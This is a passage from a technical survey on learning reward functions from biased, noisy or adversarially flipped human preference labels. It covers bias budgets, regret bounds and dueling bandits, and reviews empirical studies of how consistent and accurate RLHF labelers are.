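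Under this definition, the query bound is on the number of questions needed to learn what the labeler usually approves of, and a strong bias can lower it. A labeler who approves of a bad action 90% of the time has a margin of 0.4, while one who correctly rejects it 60% of the time has a margin of 0.1. Since the bound grows as 1/Δ², it is 16 times smaller for the first labeler, who is usually wrong. The agnostic bounds have the same limitation, because success is defined by how well the learner predicts the labeler's answers.

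### Inferring preferences and irrationality together

A learner could try to infer the bias as well as the reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines this idea in a favourable case, where the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation. The paper describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The learner has to infer both p and R from the observed behaviour.

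Every reward function fits the observed behaviour when paired with some planner. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017). For every policy, there is a reward function under which the learner's regret is at least half of the largest possible regret. The example about length is a small case of this, with a floor of 1/2 on the loss and a largest possible loss of 1.

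Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation. Three useless explanations turn out to be about as short as any:

- The person acts the same way whatever the reward is, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The person is perfectly rational, and the reward is 1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else.
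- The person always does the worst thing possible, and the reward is −1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else.

Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these three add only a few lines of code to a description of that behaviour. A realistic explanation is probably longer, since it must specify how strongly each bias acts. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this last step and support it with qualitative arguments.

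Their result about opposite rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture. If p and R explain the behaviour, so does a planner that first reverses the sign of the reward and then applies p, combined with the reward −R. This costs only a few extra lines, so simplicity cannot distinguish a reward function from its opposite. The same symmetry exists in the Bradley-Terry model, where

σ(βg) = σ((−β)·(−g)).

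Every theorem about Bradley-Terry labelers assumes that β is positive, which excludes the second reading. This is a very mild assumption about people, but no comparison could confirm it.

The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this situation with physics. If two physical theories make identical predictions, no data will change their relative probability, but a physicist can use either one to predict. A learner in the length example also keeps whatever odds it started with, but it must choose a response, and the best choice in one world is the opposite of the best choice in the other.

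Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about rewards or rationality that observation cannot supply. They don't consider this hopeless, because people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, which suggests that people already share such assumptions.

### A budget for bias

One possible assumption limits the total bias over a whole learning run. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study a learner that runs its current policy and a fixed reference policy in each of K episodes. M sources, such as human annotators or reward models, then each say which of the two trajectories is better. Let p\* be the probability that an unbiased labeler would prefer the learner's trajectory, and p the probability that a given source does. The bias budget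 ω requires, for every source,

Σ |p − p\*| ≤ ω,

where the sum runs over all K episodes. With ω = 50 and 10,000 episodes, a source may deviate by half a percentage point every time, or by 50 percentage points in 100 episodes.

Shi and colleagues measure regret by the policy's win rate against the reference policy, so regret cannot exceed K. When the learner knows how the environment behaves, their algorithm keeps regret to the order of

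d·√(K/M) + d·ω,

where d is the number of reward features. Averaging M independent answers to the same question divides the variance by M, which gives the first term. The averaged answer still deviates by up to ω in total if all the sources lean the same way, which gives the second.

The lower bound is of order max(√(K/M), ω), so the two bounds match in K, M and ω but not in d. The proof of the ω term uses another pair of worlds. In each, the learner has two actions, one of which beats the reference policy with probability 1/2 + ω/K and the other with probability 1/2. The worlds differ only in which action is better. Every source answers by tossing a fair coin, which deviates from the truth by ω/K only when the learner takes the better action, so the sources stay within the budget. Because the answers have the same distribution in both worlds, the learner takes the worse action half the time,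 averaged over the two, and loses ω/2.

The table gives √(K/M) + ω for K = 10,000, ignoring constants, logarithms and d.

| Average bias per answer | ω | 1 source | 4 sources | 16 sources | 100 sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 10 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 10 | 110 | 60 | 35 | 20 |
| 0.5 percentage points | 50 | 150 | 100 | 75 | 60 |
| 5 percentage points | 500 | 600 | 550 | 525 | 510 |

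With four sources, bias and noise contribute equally to the regret at an average bias of half a percentage point. Beyond that, bias makes up most of the regret, and extra labelers reduce only the part due to noise. At an average bias of 5 percentage points, going from 4 sources to 100 multiplies the number of answers by 25 and lowers the regret by about 7%. These figures assume all sources share the same bias. If some labelers like long answers and others like short ones, part of the bias cancels, and adding labelers helps more.

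Dividing by K gives the average regret per episode, about 1/√N + b, where N = KM is the total number of answers and b = ω/K is the average bias. To keep this below ε, the learner needs about

N = 1/(ε − b)²

answers. For ε = 0.02, that is 2,500 answers without bias, 10,000 with a bias of one percentage point and 40,000 with a bias of 1.5 points. At two points, no number is enough for this guarantee.

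A person who always likes long answers has a roughly constant b, so ω grows in proportion to K and, as Shi and colleagues state, the average regret never falls to zero. Average regret can approach zero only if the average bias does, for example because the labeler's training corrects the bias or because the learner moves on to questions that don't trigger it.

The budget counts deviations in probability, which can be small even when the bias in reward is not. If a labeler adds 0.2 to the reward of the longer response, the answer probability shifts by 5 percentage points when the two responses have nearly equal rewards, but by only 0.12 points when their rewards differ by 5. If the reference policy is weak, a source may therefore stay well within the budget and still mislead the learner about the reward by 0.2.

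Learning the environment adds a further term, √(H²·d_P³·K), where H is the number of steps per episode and d_P the number of features that describe the environment's behaviour. Extra labelers don't reduce this term, because they all judge the same two trajectories. With ten steps, five features and K = 10,000, the term is about 11,000, more than the largest possible regret. The improvement from extra labelers is therefore clearest for language models, whose environment is known because each new word is added to the text.

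The algorithm also needs an upper limit on ω in advance. If the true ω is below this limit, the bound holds with the limit in its place. If it is above, the only guarantee is that regret cannot exceed K. Shi and colleagues suggest √(K/M) as a default, which allows an average bias of half a percentage point in the example with four sources. The learner can't check this choice from the answers alone, because unbiased sources, for which ω is zero, would produce the same coin tosses as in the lower bound if both actions really tied with the reference policy. If two sources differ by ten percentage points on the same questions, at least one of them must be off by five or more, but agreement between sources doesn't rule out a shared bias.

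### How bias can multiply

The additive ω term depends on how the learner weights the answers. Shi and colleagues adapt a method from *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, a 2022 paper on problems such as click fraud, where fake visitors distort the data a website uses to choose its advertisements. A simplified calculation for T rounds and d features shows how the weights work.

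Let x be the learner's uncertainty about the chosen comparison before each answer, scaled to be at most 1. The learner's error on that comparison is at most r·x, where the radius r is about √d if the answers are honest but noisy. Because the learner becomes less uncertain as it asks, the squares of x add up to about d over all T rounds, ignoring a logarithmic factor. The sum of x is then at most √(dT), so the total error is at most √d·√(dT) = d√T.

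Now suppose that C answers are wrong in the most harmful way. Each adds up to x to the radius, so r can grow to √d + C. The total error becomes

d√T + C·√(dT),

in which the factor √T multiplies the bias. A robust learner instead gives each answer the weight min(1, a/x), so that an answer about an unfamiliar comparison counts less. A wrong answer then adds at most a to the radius. Setting a = √d/C keeps the radius below 2√d. In the rounds with reduced weights, the weighted squares equal a·x and still add up to at most about d, so the sum of x in those rounds is at most d/a = C√d. Those rounds contribute at most 2dC to the total error, and the whole is of order

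d√T + dC.

The weights depend on how uncertain the learner is about a comparison, not on whether the answer looks biased, so an honest answer to an unfamiliar question also gets less weight.

For ω = 50 and K = 10,000, a learner whose regret multiplies the bias by √K could lose about ω√K = 5,000, half of the largest possible regret, while a bias that is only added to the regret contributes 50. Shi and colleagues claim that a learner that pools all answers equally and ignores bias must lose on the order of min(ω√K, K) in some cases. Their proof turns the problem into a bandit with corrupted feedback, but it relies on earlier papers for the decisive step and doesn't construct the answers that cause the loss, so this claim is less secure than their lower bound for all learners. The mechanism is still plausible, because a few biased answers early on can make the best option look so bad that the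 learner stops trying it and keeps losing after the bias has ended.

### Budgets of flipped answers

Some theorems assume a limit on the number of answers an adversary may reverse. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) lets the adversary see the chosen pair and the labeler's true answer before deciding whether to flip that answer, and allows at most C flips in total.

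The two kinds of budget are closely related. Suppose an honest labeler prefers the long response with probability 0.50 and a biased one with probability 0.55. An adversary can imitate the biased labeler by switching one in ten of the honest labeler's short-response answers to the long response. That changes 5% of all answers, which matches the 0.05 difference in probability. A source with a total deviation of ω therefore looks like an honest source with about ω flipped answers.

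Counting the affected rounds gives a very different result from adding up the deviations. A labeler who is off by one percentage point on each of 10,000 questions uses 100 units of a budget that adds up deviations, but 10,000 units of one that counts biased rounds. Di and colleagues note that the two measures are equal in their model because every flip has size 1.

| Work | What the budget limits | Contribution to regret |
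|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Total deviation in answer probability, for each source | d·ω, in win rate |
| Di and colleagues | Number of flips, made after seeing the pair and the answer | κ·d·C, in reward |

Di and colleagues use the same kind of weights, and without flips their regret is of order κ·d·√T, where κ is the curvature constant (they use κ for its inverse, the smallest slope). They also prove a nearly matching lower bound. For the logistic curve, a refined algorithm removes κ from the term that grows with √T, but κ still multiplies C.

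Flipped labels can distort the fitted reward gap more when one option is much better than the other. At a reward gap of 4, a Bradley-Terry labeler with β = 1 errs 1.8% of the time. An adversary who doubles this error rate lowers the fitted gap to 3.3. The same shift of 1.8 percentage points at a near tie changes the fitted gap by only 0.07.

*Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022), by Saha and Gaillard, proves that, for a fixed list of options, average regret falls to zero if the total corruption grows more slowly than the number of rounds. According to Di and colleagues, the adversary in that model must choose which comparisons to corrupt before the learner picks a pair. A biased labeler sees the responses before comparing them, and so more closely resembles the adversary in Di and colleagues' model, who sees the pair first.

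According to Shi and colleagues' summary, Mandal and colleagues (2024) prove guarantees for a fixed dataset in which a given fraction of the comparisons is corrupt, under assumptions about what the dataset covers. Corrupting a fixed fraction has the same effect as a constant bias. If an adversary may flip 5% of the answers, options that should win 55% and 45% of their comparisons can both appear to win exactly half. With β = 1, these flips can hide reward gaps of up to 0.2, and collecting more comparisons does not help if the same share is flipped.

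### A lower bound for biased contexts

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, studies bias that affects only some situations. A share α of all contexts is "hard", and there the labeler favours the truly better action with probability 1/2 + ε in world "+" and 1/2 − ε in world "−". Elsewhere the answers are coin tosses. The best policies for the two worlds differ only in the hard contexts, and using the wrong one costs γ on average. Gaikwad's theorem gives a loss of at least

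(γ/4)·exp(−n·α·κ(ε)), with κ(ε) = 4ε·artanh(2ε),

after n queries. Here κ(ε) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence for one answer and has nothing to do with the curvature constant.

The exponential might suggest that the learner needs exponentially many queries, but the bound *falls* exponentially as n grows. Solving for n shows that a loss of at most η requires at least

n = log(γ/(4η)) / (α·κ(ε))

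queries, which grows only with the logarithm of 1/η. For α = 5%, ε = 0.1 and a loss of one hundredth of γ, that is about 800. After 10,000 queries, the guaranteed loss is below 10^(−18) of γ. The formula therefore doesn't support the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins".

Gaikwad also gives an upper bound for a learner with a "calibration oracle" that identifies the hard contexts. The learner takes a majority vote in those contexts, and the bound is log(γ/η)/(2αε²), or about 4,600 for the same values. This bound counts every context the learner looks at, but the learner asks about only the 5% that the oracle flags, so it needs about 230 answers.

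A more serious problem is that the learner sees only which action the labeler picked, not whether that action is truly better. Gaikwad constructs world "−" by reversing the reward in the hard contexts, and the bias reverses at the same time. The table shows the result for ε = 0.1.

| World | Better action | Labeler favours the better action | Labeler picks action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | Action 1 | 60% | 60% |
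| − | Action 2 | 40% | 60% |

The two reversals cancel, so the answers have the same distribution in both worlds, as in the example about length. The divergence per answer is therefore zero instead of κ(ε), and Gaikwad's argument gives a loss of at least γ/4 for every n. The published lower bound is weaker than this, so it still holds, but the upper bound is false. A majority vote in the hard contexts shows that the labeler prefers action 1 in both worlds, and the oracle doesn't indicate whether that preference is correct.

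If the labeler instead favoured the better action with probability 1/2 + ε in both worlds, the answers would differ and both calculations would make sense. But the labeler would then be noisy rather than biased, and the theorem would describe an ordinary majority vote in which only a share α of the contexts is informative. Gaikwad outlines simulations of the two worlds but reports no results from them.

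### What restores a finite bound

The most direct remedy is to collect a small sample of answers from a source the developer trusts, such as an expert with plenty of time. In the length example, a trusted labeler with β = 1 prefers the long response 73% of the time in world 1 and 27% in world 2. By the majority-vote bound, 25 of their answers are enough to identify the world with 95% confidence. If the bias could act separately on ten features, the learner would need roughly ten times as many trusted answers. The result will still reflect any bias the trusted labeler has.

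A regular labeler's answers can reduce the number of trusted answers needed. Suppose the learner knows the regular labeler's average answer from a large sample, and the trusted labeler answers some of the same questions. The learner then has to estimate only the average difference between the two labelers' answers. On each question the difference is −1, 0 or 1, so its variance is at most the share of questions on which they disagree. If they disagree on 10%, the variance is at most 0.1, compared with 0.25 for trusted answers alone when those are almost evenly split, so the learner needs at most 40% as many trusted answers. But two labelers who each err independently 27% of the time disagree on 39% of questions, and estimating the difference is then less efficient than using the trusted answers alone.

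A learner can use a flag for unreliable contexts to decide where to request trusted answers. Gaikwad suggests training a classifier on the errors of a preference model in a small audited sample, or flagging contexts where two models trained on different views of the data disagree. The second method can miss a bias that affects both views, because both models will learn it. Suppose 5% of contexts are unreliable, and the flag catches 80% of them but also marks 10% of the reliable ones. The trusted labeler must then handle 13.5% of all contexts, although fewer than a third of those are unreliable. Another 1% of all contexts are biased but not flagged, so further queries can't reduce the loss below a certain level.

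A developer who knows the form of the bias can correct for it without a trusted labeler. The easiest case is a labeler who reverses a known share q of answers at random. If the honest probability is p, the observed one is

p′ = q + (1 − 2q)·p,

and the learner can solve this for p. Dividing by 1 − 2q also magnifies the sampling error, so the learner needs about 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many answers. The factor is 1.6 for q = 10%, 25 for q = 40% and infinite for q = 50%. Shi and colleagues mention a training objective by Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) that removes the bias from such flips.

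To correct for a labeler's preference for longer responses, the developer might assume that length has no value of its own. The learner can then treat the whole fitted weight of length as bias and remove it, which requires estimating one extra feature. This is a normative assumption in the sense of Armstrong and Mindermann, and the developer can't test it using the labeler's answers. If longer responses really are more useful, the learner will undervalue them however many comparisons it collects. When the correction misjudges a reward gap by at most u, the learner can lose up to u on each decision.

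A second kind of feedback helps if its bias is different. Suppose comparisons imply that the long response is better by 1, with a bias of at most 2, so the true gap (the long response's reward minus the short one's) is between −1 and 3. A test of what readers remember implies that the short response is better by 1.5, with a bias of at most 1, so the gap is between −2.5 and −0.5. Only gaps between −1 and −0.5 satisfy both, so the short response is better, which comparisons alone could not have shown. The developer has to justify both limits on the bias, and the learner must put the two kinds of feedback on the same reward scale, which can take hundreds of calibration answers.

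Response times would not help with a labeler's bias toward long responses, because they depend on the gap the labeler perceives. A labeler who perceives the long response as better by 1 chooses it equally often and equally fast in both worlds.

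## What measurements of human labelers show

Researchers who collect comparisons rarely know which answer is right, so what they usually report about their labelers is how often two of them agree. Under the assumptions of the majority-vote calculation, agreement can stand in for accuracy. If two labelers err independently and each is right with probability q = 1/2 + Δ, they agree with probability

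A = q² + (1−q)² = 1/2 + 2Δ².

The margin is therefore Δ = ½·√(2A − 1), and the number of answers a majority vote needs is

n = 2·log(1/δ)/(2A − 1).

In early work on training language models, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) and Ouyang and colleagues (2022) both reported agreement of about 73%. Bai and colleagues (2022) reported about 63% between researchers and crowd workers at Anthropic. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper also reports Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When both answers are equally common, kappa equals 2A − 1, where A is the agreement rate, so the kappas for single topics can also be converted to agreement rates. The table uses δ = 0.05.

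| Labelers | Agreement | Implied accuracy | Implied Δ | Answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on law and regulation (2026) | 75% | 85% | 0.35 | 12 |
| InstructGPT labelers (2022) | 73% | 84% | 0.34 | 13 |
| Experts, all topics (2026) | 71% | 83% | 0.33 | 14 |
| Experts on the arts (2026) | 67% | 79% | 0.29 | 17 |
| Anthropic researchers and crowd workers (2022) | 63% | 75% | 0.25 | 23 |

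The formula may not hold for the last row, because it assumes equally accurate labelers, and researchers and crowd workers may differ in accuracy. For two labelers with margins Δ₁ and Δ₂, 2A − 1 equals 4·Δ₁·Δ₂, so agreement determines only the product of the margins. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, then the crowd workers were right 66% of the time, and a majority vote among crowd workers would need 57 answers instead of 23.

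By the conversion above, a perfect model would match 83% of single labels, more than the 71.4% rate at which two labelers agree. Agreement is lower because either labeler can make an error, while a perfect model loses points only for errors in the one label it is compared with. The report-writing paper nevertheless treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels, and concludes that its own model, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap. A developer who relied on that bound might stop buying labels too early.

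### Why agreement does not establish accuracy

Different kinds of labelers can produce the same agreement rate. Suppose all labelers answer correctly on the same 43% of pairs and toss a coin on the rest. Two of them then agree 71.4% of the time, which is also the rate for labelers who are right 83% of the time on every pair. But with the coin-tossing labelers, a learner would need only one answer for each pair in the 43%, and no number of answers would settle the rest.

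The experts' labels are not enough to tell these cases apart, because with three two-way answers per pair, the share of unanimous pairs depends only on the agreement rate A. It equals (3A − 1)/2, or 57% here, close to the paper's 57.8%. A fourth label would help, since all four would match on 50% of pairs in the mixed case and 47% in the uniform one.

When labelers share errors, their agreement implies a higher accuracy than they really have. The same happens when one labeler answers twice and repeats an error. Suppose labelers are right 90% of the time on four fifths of the questions, but 90% of them choose an attractive wrong answer on each of the rest. Their agreement implies an accuracy of 90%, but their real accuracy is 74%.

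A large dataset can give very stable results even when its annotators share a bias. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its annotations into random halves and compared the overall preferences in each half. The reliability was 0.975 when the advertising carried a label and 0.966 when it did not. Noise had evidently averaged out, as the majority-vote calculation predicts, but a bias common to all the annotators would appear in both halves and so would not lower the reliability.

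Selecting labelers can also raise agreement. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI evaluated prospective labelers for InstructGPT partly on how well they agreed with the designers' own rankings. The designers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. The labelers' usual answer is probably right if those preferences are the target. But if the target is what users want, the selection may have built the designers' biases into the labels, and the 73% agreement rate doesn't show whether it did.

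People may also disagree because they want different things. If 84% of a population firmly prefer one option and 16% the other, two randomly chosen people agree 73% of the time even though nobody makes a mistake. Asking each person the same question twice distinguishes this case from noise. People with firm preferences always repeat their answer, whereas people who make independent errors each time agree with themselves no more often than with each other.

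*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) made both measurements, though for ratings of how similar two responses are. When annotators saw a pair again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one on a five-point scale. Between annotators, the rank correlation was only 0.467 for overall similarity and 0.445 for similarity of meaning. One point is a loose standard on such a scale, but the pattern suggests that each annotator applied a fairly stable personal standard. Asking one of them again would mostly bring back the same standard. (The reversal says little about a bias towards the first option in preference questions, because similarity doesn't depend on the order.)

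### Asking the same person again

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two chatbot responses to questions from their own chat histories, where only one response used stored information about them. Ten of the participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. By the conversion formula, this means each answer matches the person's usual preference 80% of the time.

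That figure may be too low, because a repeat judged "about the same" counted as a failure to choose the same response. Participants gave that verdict 18% of the time in the main data. If they gave it equally often in the repeats, they reversed their choice in only about 14% of them, and when they did pick a response, it matched their usual preference about 91% of the time. Either way, seventy-five answers from ten people are too few for a precise estimate.

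Self-agreement also leaves out persistent errors, so accuracy can be lower than either 80% or 91%.

These results contradict the assumption of fully persistent errors, under which people would have repeated every choice. They only partly support the assumption of fresh errors, because after three days people may have forgotten their first answer or changed their mind. The experiment also didn't test repeating a question within minutes, when people may give the answer they remember.

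In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for repeats in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot responses. Of 683 pairs of nearly identical items rated by the same person, 136 (20%) received scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave the same routine greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three different occasions.

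Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 exact repeats, which they had selected because the scores conflicted. The scores differed by an average of 35 points. Because of how they were selected, these cases show how large inconsistencies can be but not how often they occur. In 25 of them, the researchers concluded that the annotator probably had no preference to report. Averaging many such answers gives a stable number that does not reflect what the person wants.

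### How common near ties are

Two responses can differ a great deal and still be equally good. In the memory study, a language model screened 100 candidate pairs per participant and kept the 15 with the most substantial differences based on memory. Participants still called the two responses "about the same" in 148 of 821 judgments.

Bounded noise with a useful margin is therefore implausible for pairs like these. The weaker Tsybakov condition remains untested, because a five-point scale can't distinguish a margin of 0.05 from one of 0.001.

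The researchers trained and tested their reward model only on the clearest preferences, which left 291 pairs. Its 72.8% accuracy in predicting the choices of new participants was therefore measured on an easier task than a learner faces when it can't discard the difficult pairs in advance.

### Whether errors shrink as the reward gap grows

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeler's accuracy rises with the reward gap and approaches 100%. In the memory study, people who had first called a response "much better" chose it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%), compared with 17 of 29 (59%) for "slightly better". The difference is in the predicted direction, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to 37 percentage points, even if all 75 answers are treated as independent. The 74% is also well below 100%, although people had described these preferences as strong.

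A stricter test requires researchers to know the labelers' reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox and colleagues (2022) taught people the rewards of a delivery game as amounts of money. Each move of a van costs money, reaching the destination earns 50 dollars, and hitting a sheep loses 50. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons of short clips, made by 50 people.

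They fitted the scale of the reward, which plays the role of β, and tested the predictions on answers left out of the fit. The average log loss was 0.62 for a Bradley-Terry model based on the summed reward in each clip, and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 54% and 50% for the observed answers. Part of the remaining loss comes from answers of "same", on which no model of this kind can do better than a coin toss.

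The reward gap thus predicts human choices, but the average loss doesn't show whether the logistic curve has the right shape. The data are also a poor test of whether accuracy reaches 100%, because the researchers removed anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. This is a sensible check for inattention, but it removes errors on some of the easiest questions. The memory study likewise excluded 151 of 972 judgments for failed attention checks and other problems.

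The curvature constant κ depends on how rare errors become at large gaps, where this filtering distorts the data most. The seven people in the calibration study who answered comparisons almost perfectly are too few to settle the matter.

### Summed reward or regret

Knox and colleagues were mainly interested in what people compare when they watch two clips. Most reward learners assume it is the summed reward. The alternative is regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If chance plays no part in the environment, the regret of a clip is

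V\*(start) − [summed reward + V\*(end)],

where V\* is the total reward the best policy would earn from a given position.

Suppose it costs the van 2 dollars to cross a brick cell and 1 dollar to cross a cell of plain road. Clip A shows three moves over brick along the best route, which cost 6 dollars. Clip B shows three moves over plain road in the wrong direction, which cost 3 dollars, and returning will cost another 3. B's summed reward is higher by 3, but A has a regret of 0 and B has a regret of 6. With β = 1, the summed-reward model predicts that 95% of people choose B, while the regret model predicts that 99.8% choose A.

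The regret model predicted the human answers better, with a loss of 0.57, which means it typically gave a probability of about 57% to the answer the person chose. Even among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to choose the clip that left the van in a better position relative to where it began. If the right answer is the clip with the higher sum of true reward, people are systematically wrong on some questions, even though they know the reward and want the van to earn as much as possible.

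The learner needed more queries when it used the wrong model of labelers, summed reward instead of regret. With between about 18 and 90 answers, it found a near-optimal policy more often if it assumed regret. With about 180 answers or more, it always found one under either model. The comparison favors summed reward because the researchers had collected a second batch of pairs solely to help that model. Without those pairs, the learner that assumed summed reward produced a policy worse than random.

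Part of the difficulty would remain even if people judged by summed reward. Adding a constant to the reward of every step wouldn't change their comparisons of equally long clips, but it can change the best policy in a game that ends at the destination. If each move earned 1 dollar instead of costing 1, the van would do best to drive around forever. Regret changes with the constant, so answers based on regret can rule out that reward function.

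*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers a learner that assumes people judge by summed reward when they actually judge by regret. The learner then mistakes the optimal advantage for the reward. The optimal advantage is zero for the best action in a situation and negative for all others, so always choosing the action with the highest advantage is still optimal. But the advantage depends on the environment as well as the reward. If a road closes, the reward for taking a detour stays the same, but the detour may now be the best route. Its advantage would then change, and the learner could choose the wrong route by relying on its old values.

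For clips with several steps, these findings contradict realizability in its usual form, where the learner fits only summed rewards. They don't carry over directly to language models, because most training treats a whole response as a single step. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that the difference between the preference models then largely disappears. The memory study could not detect cycles, because finding one requires the same person to compare at least three options with each other, and participants saw only two responses to each question.

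### Training people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change the labelers instead of the model. They used the delivery game again and compared each group with a control group. The table shows whether people's choices moved towards the intended model.

| Intervention | People per group | Towards summed reward | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity next to each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
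| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teaching it in one game, testing in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Changing only the wording of the question | 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Not significantly |

Displaying the quantity is only a demonstration, because it requires the reward the learner is trying to find. Teaching and rewording are practical, but the groups were small. The tests also compared individual answers, and each person gave many, so the results are probably less certain than the p-values suggest.

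In the new game, the regret model fitted even untrained people's choices better than the summed-reward model fitted the choices of people trained in summed reward. The wording of questions also had unintended effects. In a version of the game with random outcomes, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to direct attention to expected results, but the only significant shift was towards regret.

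Closer agreement with the assumed model did not always help the learner. After people learned to judge by summed reward, their answers fitted that model better, but reward functions learned from those answers led to near-optimal behaviour less often than reward functions learned from the control group's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that summed-reward comparisons leave out. A theorem that depends only on how well the labeler fits the model would have predicted an improvement.

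They suspect that fatigue explains why regret didn't carry over to the new game. People trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating than those trained in summed reward, but these self-reports don't show how accuracy changes over a session. Drift over longer periods is better documented for political opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by Converse, in which people's answers to some questions correlated only weakly with their answers months later.

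Labelers' answers can also depend on how the answers will be used. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their judgments when they believed a system would learn from them. A single list of probabilities can't describe such a labeler unless the use stays fixed.

### Wording, leniency and shared bias

Ghafouri and colleagues also measured the effect of wording in PluriHarms, where 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. In 281 cases, the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning. The ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of these cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrased version. The 281 cases come from only three pairs of prompts, so the percentages may not hold for other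 questions.

The paper's headline inconsistency rate for this dataset, 36%, is less informative because it includes 392 cases in which the two prompts differed in meaning and the researchers expected one to be rated higher. In 8% of those cases, annotators rated the other prompt higher by more than 15 points.

The less consistent half of annotators also rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that the errors tend in one direction instead of cancelling out. The scale could produce part of the pattern, because someone who gives almost every prompt a score near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. It's also unclear which verdicts are right, and the paper leaves open whether removing these annotators would improve a reward model.

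Consistency checks can't detect every bias. An annotator who always understands "helpful" as "informative" will pass them, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, and so will one who always prefers the longer response. None of these measurements therefore establishes that the more probable answer is correct. That assumption can be tested only where someone knows the right answer independently, as in the delivery game.

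Replacing people with a language model can introduce another bias. In the memory study, a language-model judge and reward models trained on other data both chose the personalised response substantially more often than the participants did. The judge, which was given the participants' stored information, matched only 59.6% of their clear preferences, and the reward models averaged 58.8%.

### Choosing queries for real labelers

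In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, no method gained an advantage from choosing its queries when the labels came from crowd workers, although results with simulated answers had looked more promising. The simulated labeler followed a Bradley-Terry model with β = 7 and erred on roughly 5% to 15% of questions. Each learner chose 60 questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs of clips, and the experiment covered 12 tasks with 12 runs each.

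Three of the five methods learned significantly faster with chosen questions than with random ones, as measured by a score for how quickly their predictions improved. An ensemble of five neural networks gained 0.12 on this score, and two other methods gained 0.04 and 0.03. The paper's own method gained only 0.01 (p = 0.077), and the fifth method did slightly worse with chosen questions than with random ones.

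The paper suggests that these gains disappeared with crowd labels because the answers mixed several people's preferences. It doesn't report that chosen questions did worse than random ones.

Even the simulated gains might not have produced better behaviour. Policies trained on the learned rewards performed about equally well across methods, although the reward models differed greatly in how well they predicted preferences.
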